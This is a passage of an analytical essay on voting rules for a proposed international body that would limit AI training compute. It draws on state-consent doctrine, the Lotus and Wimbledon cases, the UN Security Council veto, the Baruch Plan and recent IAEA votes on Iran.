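Organisations with more founding members are much less likely to use unanimity. Blake and Payton estimate that the chance is about 50% with five founding members, about 25% with fifteen and almost zero above forty, where majority voting becomes more than 90% likely. These figures exclude organisations founded by major powers and those concerned with security, lending or trade in a single commodity.

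A focus on international security has the opposite effect, raising the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points in an organisation of average size. Blake and Payton attribute this to states' desire to keep control where their core interests are at stake. Having a major power among the founders makes weighted voting about eight percentage points more likely, so weighted votes may be one way to bring in a frontier state. These findings conflict for a thirty-state AI body. Its large size would favour majority voting, its concern with security would favour unanimity, and its dependence on two major powers would favour weighted voting.

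Like the OPCW's Executive Council, many international organisations often decide by consensus regardless of the voting rules in their charters (Payton 2010, an earlier study by one of the dataset's creators). The 46% therefore includes organisations whose members are seldom outvoted.

A more serious difficulty is that states chose these rules. If they agree to majority voting mainly where little is at stake, its popularity is poor evidence of what they would accept for AI. The early history fits this explanation. International technical unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Forethought reports that states gave up their vetoes partly because the unions had limited scope and authority. The strong preference for unanimity in security organisations also fits. Blake and Payton's dataset includes each organisation's subject but doesn't measure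 how much a member could lose in a vote, so it can't show whether states accepted majority voting despite high stakes or because the stakes were low.

States may also accept majority voting where they can easily leave. In the data used by Daßler and colleagues, 41% of organisations with unanimity have a withdrawal clause in their founding treaty, as do 57% of those with majority voting and 77% of those with weighted voting. Daßler and colleagues interpret the clause as insurance for states that expect to be outvoted. An AI body's treaty could include one, but a limit on training would achieve little once a frontier state had withdrawn.

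### Delay, and a frontier state's lead

The harm from delay depends on which rules apply until the members agree. Suppose developers may freely train models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP until the body lowers its threshold. If all thirty states must agree, and each has an independent 0.95 chance of voting yes at every annual vote, the average wait after the first attempt is more than three and a half years. If the compute used to train frontier systems kept doubling every six months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. Real objectors seldom change their minds at random from year to year, so the wait could easily be longer.

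Now suppose the treaty starts with the strict limit and requires unanimity to relax it. The same deadlock keeps the limit in place, which delays companies that want to train larger models. It would be consistent for someone mainly worried about dangerous AI to favour majority voting to tighten a limit and unanimity to relax it. A frontier state mainly worried about its lead might want the reverse.

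For such a state, losing a vote could do lasting harm. Most regulations cost money, and other governments can compensate for that. A lead in a technology with military uses is much harder to price, and a state that gives it up may never get it back. An equal limit on the rival would reduce the harm, provided the rival obeyed it. Still, Buchanan and Tullock expect people to demand something close to unanimity when they could suffer a loss this severe.

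Unanimity can also serve the other twenty-eight states, which need the frontier states as members. Blake and Payton argue that a veto makes an organisation more attractive to join. They add that states have little reason to break a decision they could have blocked, which matters when nobody can force a great power to comply. A veto may also allow a body to do more, even if it decides more slowly. Buchanan and Tullock argue that, up to a point, people will let a group decide more matters if more of its members have to agree. A frontier state might let a body set training limits if it could veto them, but only let it publish advice if a majority could decide.

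A body could also keep some vetoes and still act much more often than the thirty-state example suggests. If only the two frontier states held vetoes, and each independently supported a proposal with probability 0.95, both would support it about 90% of the time, compared with 21% for all thirty states. Unanimity also lets any of the other twenty-eight states, which have much less to lose from the threshold, hold out for a payment. The example is therefore a much better argument against a veto for every member than against one for the United States and China. This assumes that the two usually agree. If each independently supported only half of all proposals, three quarters would fail however the other twenty-eight voted.

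## The objection from sovereignty

A government can reject majority voting even if it accepts that quicker decisions would usually serve it well. It can say that other governments have no right to decide what its companies build, however the costs and benefits come out. In steps, the argument is:

1. Only rules that a state has consented to can bind it.
2. Consent to a voting procedure is not consent to each result.
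3. AI limits touch national security and economic power, where a state has most reason to insist on its own consent.
4. So a majority may not, or at least should not, bind a state to an AI limit that it opposed.

"May not" is a claim about law, while "should not" is a claim about what would be right or wise. The point about security does not support the legal claim. If consent to a voting procedure could not bind a state to the results, that would be as true of votes on postage as of votes on AI. It would also void the clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention, accepted by all 193 parties, that allows a two-thirds vote to change the list of controlled chemicals.

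### The *Lotus* case

In 1926 the French steamship *Lotus* and the Turkish steamship *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France protested that Turkey could not do so unless a rule of international law gave it jurisdiction. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, which decided in 1927 that Turkey needed no such rule. The court reasoned that the rules binding independent states come from their own free will, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

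Lawyers have inferred from this that a state may do whatever no rule forbids. On that principle, the United States and China may let their companies train models of any size until they agree otherwise. In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) uses a river to explain why this default is not neutral. A state upriver may pollute the water until it agrees to stop, so the state downriver has to persuade, pay or pressure it. A government that fears advanced AI is in the downriver state's position, because the need for consent protects other states' freedom to develop the technology and gives that government no comparable protection.

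However, the *Lotus* judgment does not require every state to agree to every rule. The court mentioned usages that states generally accept as well as treaties, and such customs can bind a state that never accepted them. Guzman notes that a state can escape a custom only by objecting openly and consistently before it becomes law, which a state founded later cannot do. Some lawyers treat silence as consent, but a government may stay silent because the rule hardly affects it or because objecting would be awkward. A few prohibitions, including those on genocide, slavery and torture, bind all states even without their consent.

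The claim that only consent can bind a state is false as a general statement about international law, but it is close to true for an AI body. Custom grows out of what states do over time, so they cannot create a custom against training above 10²⁴ FLOP by meeting and agreeing on one. Guzman himself concludes that neither custom nor the absolute prohibitions can meet current needs. A frontier state that stays out of an AI treaty will not be bound by votes taken under it.

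### What a state agrees to when it accepts a vote

Four years before *Lotus*, the same court considered whether a state gives up sovereignty by accepting a treaty obligation. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all countries at peace with it. Germany argued that it had to remain neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and that a treaty could not take away its basic right to do so. The court ruled against Germany in 1923. It accepted that the treaty restricted Germany's sovereign rights, but held that the power to enter into such commitments is itself an attribute of sovereignty.

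*Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a paper on the case, argues that this reasoning let the court avoid the apparent conflict between sovereignty and international rules. A state that could not bind itself would have less power than one that could, just as a person whom no court will hold to a contract finds it hard to borrow money.

*Wimbledon* does not settle whether a state can agree in advance to results it cannot foresee, because the treaty already specified Germany's duty. *Lotus*, the leading authority for state consent, is more relevant because of how it was decided. France and Turkey agreed to let the court decide without knowing who would win. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case against France. France was bound by a result it opposed because it had agreed to the procedure.

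The sovereignty argument depends on using "consent" in two senses. *Lotus* and *Wimbledon* support the claim that states must consent to be bound, but only if accepting a treaty or a procedure counts as consent. In that sense, a state that ratified a majority clause has consented, and the legal conclusion fails. The claim that accepting a procedure is not enough relies on a stricter sense, in which a state must agree to each decision separately. A rule requiring that kind of consent does not describe the law that states actually follow.

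A better reply from defenders of consent is that this kind of consent comes in degrees. Judges are supposed to apply existing law, whereas a voting body makes new rules. A government that ratifies an AI treaty in 2027 cannot know what a majority will want in 2040, or what a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will be able to do by then. It may also be unable to leave. As Finke notes, the Vienna Convention generally does not let a party withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

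Walther Schücking, the German judge in the *Wimbledon* case, proposed one way to keep states from being bound to more than they agreed to. His dissent (Schücking, 1923) treated the right of passage as an exceptional burden on German territory and argued that the court should interpret it to limit German sovereignty as little as possible. The majority agreed that such a clause should be read narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, but not in a way that contradicts its plain words. Under the majority's approach, a vote to lower an AI treaty's threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would stand if the text clearly allowed it. If the treaty allowed only "technical adjustments", the objector could reasonably argue that those words don't cover a cut to 10¹⁸ FLOP.

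### Whether the law should require consent

The legal argument is weak once a state has joined. The moral argument needs more attention. Guzman attacks it directly, though he finds some merit in each of the three reasons he considers for requiring consent.

One reason to require consent is that nobody can force most states to obey international law, and they may ignore rules they never accepted. Guzman replies that consent is a poor guide to compliance. Developing countries accepted the intellectual property rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) because they could not join without them, and many then complied badly. He adds that a rule, such as the law against war crimes, can be worth having even if states often break it. That example may not carry over to AI. One army's restraint spares civilians even when the other side commits atrocities, but if only one frontier state obeys a limit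 on AI training, the other could take the lead.

Another reason is legitimacy. Guzman answers that almost nobody would think it legitimate to require unanimity for domestic laws, because small groups could then block whatever they disliked. The third reason is welfare, since a veto protects a state from rules that would harm it. Guzman accepts this but thinks the resulting bias towards the status quo does more harm than good, because vetoes also block rules that would help states as a whole.

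The philosophical reply to Guzman is that states are not like citizens. Citizens of a democracy share a legislature, can vote out the people who make their laws, and may well be in the majority on the next vote after losing one. A state outvoted in an AI body may have none of these advantages. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, defends a specifically democratic form of state consent, in which a government's agreement carries weight because the government answers to people who will live under the rule. This position is stronger than the simple claim that states are sovereign. But Besson concedes some ground to Guzman by accepting, in introducing a collection on consent, that domestic legal theory no longer bases the authority of law on consent.

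Besson's version also gives the United States a principled reason to distrust a majority that includes authoritarian governments. It gives China, which is not a democracy, little basis for the same objection, yet a limit on AI would need China's participation.

Guzman wants international organisations to issue more recommendations without unanimous support, and wants states to feel more pressure to follow them. He does not recommend a world legislature. He says proposals for global democracy "smack of the utopian" and opposes unlimited delegation to international organisations. He shows that requiring consent has drawbacks, which may outweigh its benefits. But even he, one of the sharpest critics of the consent requirement, does not expect states to let a majority make binding rules on the matters they care about most.

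According to *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014), critics in the 1990s attacked the requirement of state consent mainly on moral grounds such as human rights. Since about 2000, critics have more often complained that it prevents states from supplying global public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from. Avoiding an AI catastrophe would be one of these. Many such critics expect or hope that powerful institutions with majority voting will take over.

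Krisch finds that states have mostly bypassed consent instead of replacing it with votes. Competition law is one of his examples. No global treaty governs cartels, but in 1945 a US court held that American law applied to agreements foreign companies made abroad if the agreements were meant to affect the American market and did so. European authorities later claimed similar powers. The European Union's AI threshold affects American companies similarly. This weakens the sovereignty objection, because a state that refuses to join a voting body may still have to live with rules made by others. It also weakens the hope that frustration with consent will lead states to accept majority voting, since a powerful state can often get its way alone. Krisch has some sympathy with the case for dispensing with consent but considers it one-sided, because it leaves out where decisions ought to be made.

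### Security and economic power

It is hard to dispute that AI limits affect security, but less clear what follows from this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how other countries might react if the United States seemed likely to develop, well before anyone else, AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Rivals might fear that this would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. They might see this as a threat to their survival as states and consider attacking first. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible, but the fear alone could be dangerous.

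If that fear is reasonable, sovereignty is at stake whichever way a vote goes. A limit on training takes away some of the leader's freedom to run its own affairs, but having no limit may put other states' independence at risk. The problem remains even when the laboratories are privately owned. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. A government that appeals to sovereignty against a training limit therefore has to explain why its own freedom should count for more than other states' safety.

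Finke expects governments to weigh the same conflict when they negotiate. He ranks preserving sovereignty second among the things they would probably want from the conditions for relaxing an AI limit, behind accuracy about whether the danger has passed. The ranking is his judgment, not a survey of governments. He also assumes that the more a government fears AI, the less it will insist on sovereignty, and points to the nuclear inspections that states accepted in the 1960s and after, when they took the risk of nuclear war very seriously. The importance of security can therefore push a government either way, because it increases the potential harm both from losing a vote and from having no agreement.

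Finke considers requiring states to get approval from a council of AI experts before relaxing a limit. He warns that a government might weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from the experts, or be less cautious than they are, and would then see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty. The same would apply if a majority of states held that power. A government might find it easier to accept a vote on whether a model has passed an agreed test than a vote on how much risk the world should take.

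### The objection in domestic courts

Governments sign treaties, but constitutions usually give the legislature a role in accepting them. The domestic form of the objection is that a vote in an international body could create national law that no elected legislature has approved. An American court and a German court have each ruled on versions of this objection.

The American case is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), decided by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to phase out a pesticide called methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. At a later meeting, the parties agreed on exemptions for 2005 and attached conditions, including that countries should take existing stocks into account before allowing new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental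 group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for permitting more than those conditions allowed.

The court ruled for the agency, holding that the parties' later decisions were international commitments and not law that American courts could enforce. Treating them as law would have let an international body make rules for Americans without any further act of Congress. The court thought this would raise serious constitutional problems and refused to assume that Congress had intended it.

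The holding is narrower than opponents of international bodies sometimes suggest. The court left open the possibility that Congress could give such decisions legal force, and it did not release the United States from any duty it owed other countries. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. The ruling also did not depend on majority voting, because the United States had joined the consensus on the exemptions. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* describes the conferences in which treaty parties meet as essentially "international legislatures". After *NRDC*, however, their decisions do not become law for private companies in the United States, as a legislature's would, unless Congress makes them so.

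In the thirty-state dispute, a vote to lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore bind the United States internationally while leaving American companies free, under American law, to ignore it. Congress could reduce this gap by passing a law in advance that required a federal agency to enforce the treaty's threshold as the members revised it. The court avoided deciding whether the Constitution allows Congress to hand over that power.

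In June 2009 the German Constitutional Court limited how the German government can agree to change the European Union's voting rules. The Lisbon Treaty contains "bridging clauses", which let governments move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting without a full treaty amendment. Under the general clause, all the governments must agree, and any national parliament can block the move by objecting within six months. The court held that parliament's silence was not enough for Germany, and that the German government may agree to use the clause only after both chambers of parliament have passed a law approving it. For some special clauses, confined to subjects the treaty already defines well enough, the court required parliamentary approval but not a formal law.

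Germany's constitutional court found the Lisbon Treaty compatible with the German constitution, including the provisions that let other governments outvote Germany on many subjects. It objected to a German law accompanying the treaty, which gave parliament too small a role, and Germany ratified the treaty only after parliament had corrected that law. The court also insisted that the Union must not be able to extend its own powers. The judgment binds only German institutions, and it concerns a union with an elected parliament and its own court, so a constitutional court might well be stricter about a new global body with neither. Still, the judgment offers a useful principle that a parliament can approve majority decisions in advance if it knows roughly what they will be about, but should get another say when the subject or the voting rule changes.

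### Whose majority?

Even with a legislature's approval, a majority of states may represent a small minority of people. Under one state, one vote, the 97 least populous of the UN's 193 members could outvote the rest with less than 5% of the world's population. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The German court raised a milder form of this problem in the Lisbon case. It noted that a citizen's vote for the European Parliament can carry about twelve times as much weight in a small member state as in a large one, and concluded that the European Parliament could not fully substitute for national parliaments.

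A veto does no better by the same test. The United States has less than 5% of the world's people, so an American veto would let a government chosen by that small share decide for everyone else. Defenders of the veto can reply that it only stops new rules and imposes nothing. That reply is persuasive if the status quo is harmless to the blocked majority, but much less so if a model trained in one country could injure people in all the others, because the majority then has to bear a risk it voted to reduce.

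Neither a state's consent nor its vote gives a say to people whom its government fails to represent. Guzman admits that consent may not show that a rule is good for a state's population if its rulers pursue other interests, and the same doubt applies to votes. Counting population as well as states would give larger populations more weight, but a government that never consulted its people would still decide how to use that weight.

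So democratic principles don't favor either side in every case. They weigh against letting a bare majority of small states set limits that fall on a few large ones, and equally against letting one state veto a limit on dangers that everyone shares.

### Weaker states and the leaders' advantage

Governments without frontier AI companies have their own sovereignty objection, that limits could make the leaders' advantage permanent. If a treaty bans new training above 10²⁵ FLOP but allows existing models to stay in use, countries that already have such models keep them and everyone else must stay behind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent, recognising five nuclear powers and requiring all other members to remain without nuclear weapons. Guzman judges it very successful overall, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four acquired nuclear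 weapons.

Weaker states also have less reason to trust consent as a protection. Pellet points out in *Consenting Is Not Willing* that a state may consent to a rule it does not want because it has no real choice. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, the source of the duty in *Wimbledon*, under the threat of renewed war. Benvenisti and Downs (2014) argue in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent* that powerful states use a scattered collection of treaties to their own benefit, so that for most other states consent becomes a formality that hides submission to power. They borrow the lawyer Joseph Weiler's comparison of most states' consent to that of computer users upgrading an operating system.

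The WTO's intellectual property rules show how hard it can be to tell bargaining from pressure. On one reading that Guzman offers, rich countries gave poorer ones better access to their markets in exchange for stronger patents and copyrights. On the other, rich countries replaced the old trading system with a new one, and poorer countries had to accept the rules or lose their place in world trade. A future offer of AI chips in return for accepting a training limit could also be read either way.

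This objection is not really an argument against majority voting. In the thirty-state body, the states without frontier companies would hold twenty-eight of the votes, and majority rule might be their best means of changing an unfair limit later. They would object instead to a founding treaty that fixed the limit in the leaders' favour and then required unanimity to change it. They might also doubt promises to share the benefits of AI afterwards because, as Patell and Guest explain, penalties for breaking them that look large today may seem trivial to a country that has since become far more powerful.

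Majority voting would protect these states only if they could vote freely. A poor country that depends on a frontier state for chips, loans or defence may vote as that state wishes.

### Narrow mandates and open-ended ones

The objection is strongest against a treaty that lets a majority take "all measures necessary for safe AI". A state ratifying that text could not tell whether it was agreeing to occasional reports or to the closure of its data centres, so its consent would mean little. The German court's reasoning also counts against letting a majority add subjects to the body's mandate, or replace unanimity with majority voting, without new domestic approval.

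A narrower power is much easier to defend. Suppose the treaty allows two thirds of all members to set the threshold anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP for the next ten years, and requires a new ratification for anything outside that range. A legislature can then consider the strictest possible result before it agrees. If it finds 10²⁴ intolerable, it can refuse to ratify or ask for a different range. Letting states opt out of particular decisions would protect them further but would somewhat weaken the limit.

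A narrow mandate may go out of date. If better algorithms made models trained with 10²³ FLOP dangerous after five years, a majority vote could not bring those models under the treaty, and every member would have to consent again. A wider range would last longer but would require more trust at the start. Negotiators could define the range by measured capability instead of compute, but this would leave more to the judgment of whoever did the measuring, and a suspicious government would expect to lose control through those judgments.

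A frontier state may still refuse even the narrow version, since sovereignty includes the right to stay out, and a government may reasonably decide that its lead is worth more than any limit on its rival. If it ratifies, however, it could not challenge a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP merely because it had voted against it, though it could still challenge one of 10¹⁸ because it had never agreed to a threshold so low.

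## Vetoes for the great powers: the Security Council, the Baruch Plan and the IAEA

A powerful state that fears being outvoted can stay out of an international body or ask to join on special terms. Under a great-power veto, most members accept majority decisions, but a few powerful members can each block them. In the UN Security Council, the permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) hold this veto. The two frontier AI states, the United States and China, therefore already have a veto in the UN body responsible for enforcement.

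### Article 27

The Council has fifteen members, ten of which the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any nine votes are enough to decide a procedural matter. Other decisions also need nine votes, but these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member must vote no to veto a decision. The Council does not treat an abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

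Two votes on Iran in September 2026 show the difference between procedural and substantive decisions. Russia and China opposed holding a meeting on UN sanctions but lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, because adopting an agenda is procedural and cannot be vetoed. A week later, a draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor those sanctions received the same tally but failed because the two votes against it were vetoes, as Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* recounts.

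Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions, even if they have no veto and had no seat when the Council voted. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The five permanent members can also block any attempt to remove their veto, because Charter amendments take effect only once all five have ratified them.

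### The bargain of 1945

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the scope of the veto in 1944. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled it at Yalta in February 1945, keeping the veto for enforcement decisions but not for procedural ones.

The United States wanted a veto too. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that American experts spent a long time looking for a formula that would let the Council override a permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let other governments send American forces into an unknown future war without its consent. The administration also assumed that Congress would never give so much authority to an untried organisation.

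Fifty governments then negotiated the Charter in San Francisco. Australia led an attempt to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, but it failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers had made clear that there would be no organisation without the veto. To make the point, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates.

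According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto, and the other states insisted in return on requiring more than a simple majority. Even if all five permanent members agree, they now need the votes of four elected members. Smaller states also had practical reasons to accept the veto. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had never included the United States, and without a veto the Council might vote to use force against a great power and start a world war instead of preventing one.

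States without a veto consented to the UN Charter, which is good evidence that states will accept being outvoted on security by a body that exempts the most powerful. But they had to choose between this Charter and none in the last months of a world war, so their consent is weaker evidence of what they would have accepted freely.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for majority voting on a dangerous new technology is a proposal the United States made a year later. In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states, the eleven then on the Security Council plus Canada, to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. In March the US government published a plan drafted by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of technical consultants under David Lilienthal. The consultants thought inspection alone would not work,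 because making nuclear fuel for a power plant involves most of the same steps as making it for a bomb. They wanted an international authority to own and run the dangerous activities.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. Under the proposal, an international authority would own or control every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Once the authority was working, bomb production would stop and the United States would destroy its existing bombs.

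Baruch's plan added punishment for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The Security Council would decide the response, and no permanent member could veto it. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the Commission. The consultants had estimated that a state that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough weapons to be a serious threat, but Baruch thought it might need as little as three months.

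The American delegation argued that the clause left the Charter's veto intact, since states would enter the new treaty freely and the clause would apply only to atomic energy. The *Wimbledon* case used the same argument, that a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to be bound. But American officials expected any violator to be the Soviet Union or one of its allies, so they didn't expect to need the veto they were offering to give up.

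Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed penalties, apparently because they considered them politically unworkable at the time. Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise says automatic punishment went much further than the two men had recommended.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June. He proposed a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. A committee would study how to make states comply, including through sanctions. He defended the veto and said members should resist attempts to undermine it.

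By December, Baruch was demanding an immediate decision. Time's *Atomic Age: The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported his demand. On 30 December, the Commission nevertheless adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

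The report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the clause limiting the veto needed Soviet consent. The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but its vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the talks had stopped by the end of November.

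### How much the veto clause mattered

People at the time had good reason to blame the clause. According to Wu, Gromyko responded directly to the American plan in his opening speech only by defending the veto. Peter Kihss, who covered the December vote for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the veto the only major point on which the Commission diverged (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Department of Energy's official history, *international control*, also says that the Soviet Union was unwilling to give up its veto, but adds that the Soviets' stated reason for abstaining was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

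That second ground points to a dispute about timing. Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was in place, at a stage the plan never precisely defined. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The American order would have preserved the US monopoly for an unknown period, while the Soviet order would have removed the main US counterweight to a much larger Soviet army before anyone could check for hidden bombs. No voting rule could have resolved this. An AI treaty that let the leaders keep their existing models could run into the same dispute, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues for a similar warning.

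Inspection and ownership were another obstacle, because foreign officials would have run plants inside the Soviet Union and might have discovered military weaknesses there. Documents from Stalin's papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

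The Soviet Union also had few votes on its side. In 1948 its delegate Andrei Vyshinsky complained that the proposed agency would be a trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a majority. His complaint had some basis, since only Poland had joined the Soviet abstention in 1946. As Buchanan and Tullock warned, a state that can predict it will usually lose has little reason to accept majority rule.

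Stalin may not have wanted any agreement. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and four decades later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A recollection that late is imperfect evidence, but the programme is hard to reconcile with a serious intention to disarm.

The veto clause was probably enough to prevent Soviet acceptance, but dropping it would probably not have produced a treaty. In July 1946 Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts, and in 1947 the Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, several on matters other than punishment. Wu cites the arms control historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's view that Baruch's position let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the founding principle of the UN without having to explain what control they would accept.

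The Soviet Union did accept some majority voting. On the day of the December vote, Gromyko said it was "indisputable" that inspection bodies should decide by majority in appropriate cases. Bechhoefer thought the Americans could have used a similar Soviet offer in 1947 to move the talks on to the control agency's powers, a less sensitive subject. The offer was vague and may have been tactical, but it suggests that a great power that expects to be outvoted may accept majority voting on inspections well before it accepts it on punishment.

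Abolishing the veto would not have made violators easier to punish. Lilienthal's board assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war. Even if the Council had voted ten to one for sanctions against the Soviet Union, each of the ten governments would still have had to decide whether to fight.

### Majority voting at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has far less power than Baruch's Authority would have had. It owns no national nuclear plants. Its inspectors check whether states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are diverting nuclear material to make them. A Board of Governors made up of 35 member states oversees this work, and no member has a veto.

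The IAEA Board makes most decisions by a simple majority of members present and voting, so abstentions don't count. These include findings that a state has broken its inspection agreement. The Board needs two thirds to set the budget, choose the director general or reconsider a rejected amendment. Suspending a member takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where every member has a seat.

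On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. The Agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, gives the reason as Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The main votes on Iran have divided as follows:

| Board decision | For | Against | Abstained |
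|---|---|---|---|
| Report Iran to the Security Council, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| Find Iran in non-compliance, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Demand an account of its enriched uranium, June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Report Iran to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

All four decisions would have passed easily under a rule requiring two thirds of the votes cast. Only the 2006 decision would have passed if the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes; the referral of September 2026 would have failed by one vote. Russia and China voted against all three recent resolutions but could not block them.

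### What followed the finding

Iran rejected the June 2025 finding and announced a new uranium enrichment site the same day. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The Agency halted its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that nothing could suspend the inspection agreement.

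In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

The attacks make it hard to tell how Iran would have responded to the vote alone. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons and says that access to the bombed sites is physically impossible. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that in June 2026 Araghchi asked whether the Agency was again providing political cover for attacks. The finding did not authorise force, and no evidence here shows that it caused the Israeli attack. But an accused state could reasonably fear that others will use a majority's finding to justify action the majority never approved.

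After more fighting began in February 2026, the Board voted on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, the strongest step it had left. Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* describes the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. They had already said in a joint statement with Iran that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

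On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate of the Security Council's panel of experts on Iran sanctions. The panel would have supported the Council's sanctions committee, which already had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but still had no access to the bombed sites on 19 November, when Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. According to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, that would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Agency reported in November that it could not conclude that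 Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

The 2006 referral had a different result. Russia and China voted for it, and the Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board had the same voting rule both times, but the veto-holding states' willingness to act differed.

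### Ways round the Council veto

The best-known way around a veto is the General Assembly's *Uniting for Peace* resolution of November 1950. The Security Council had been able to support South Korea that summer only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. Under the resolution, if a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can take up the matter immediately. It can recommend collective measures, including armed force for a breach of the peace or aggression. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto.

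But the Assembly can only recommend, and its recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive, so the Assembly can, for example, send peacekeepers to a country that agrees to receive them, but only the Council can order coercive action.

In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Security Council action over their attack on Egypt, the General Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, largely because the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Russia stayed, and no country was both able and willing to make it leave.

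Another approach is to make the penalty automatic. In 2015 the Council suspended its sanctions on Iran in support of a nuclear agreement. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the United States, Britain or France could each ensure that the sanctions returned, and Russia and China could no longer use their vetoes to protect Iran.

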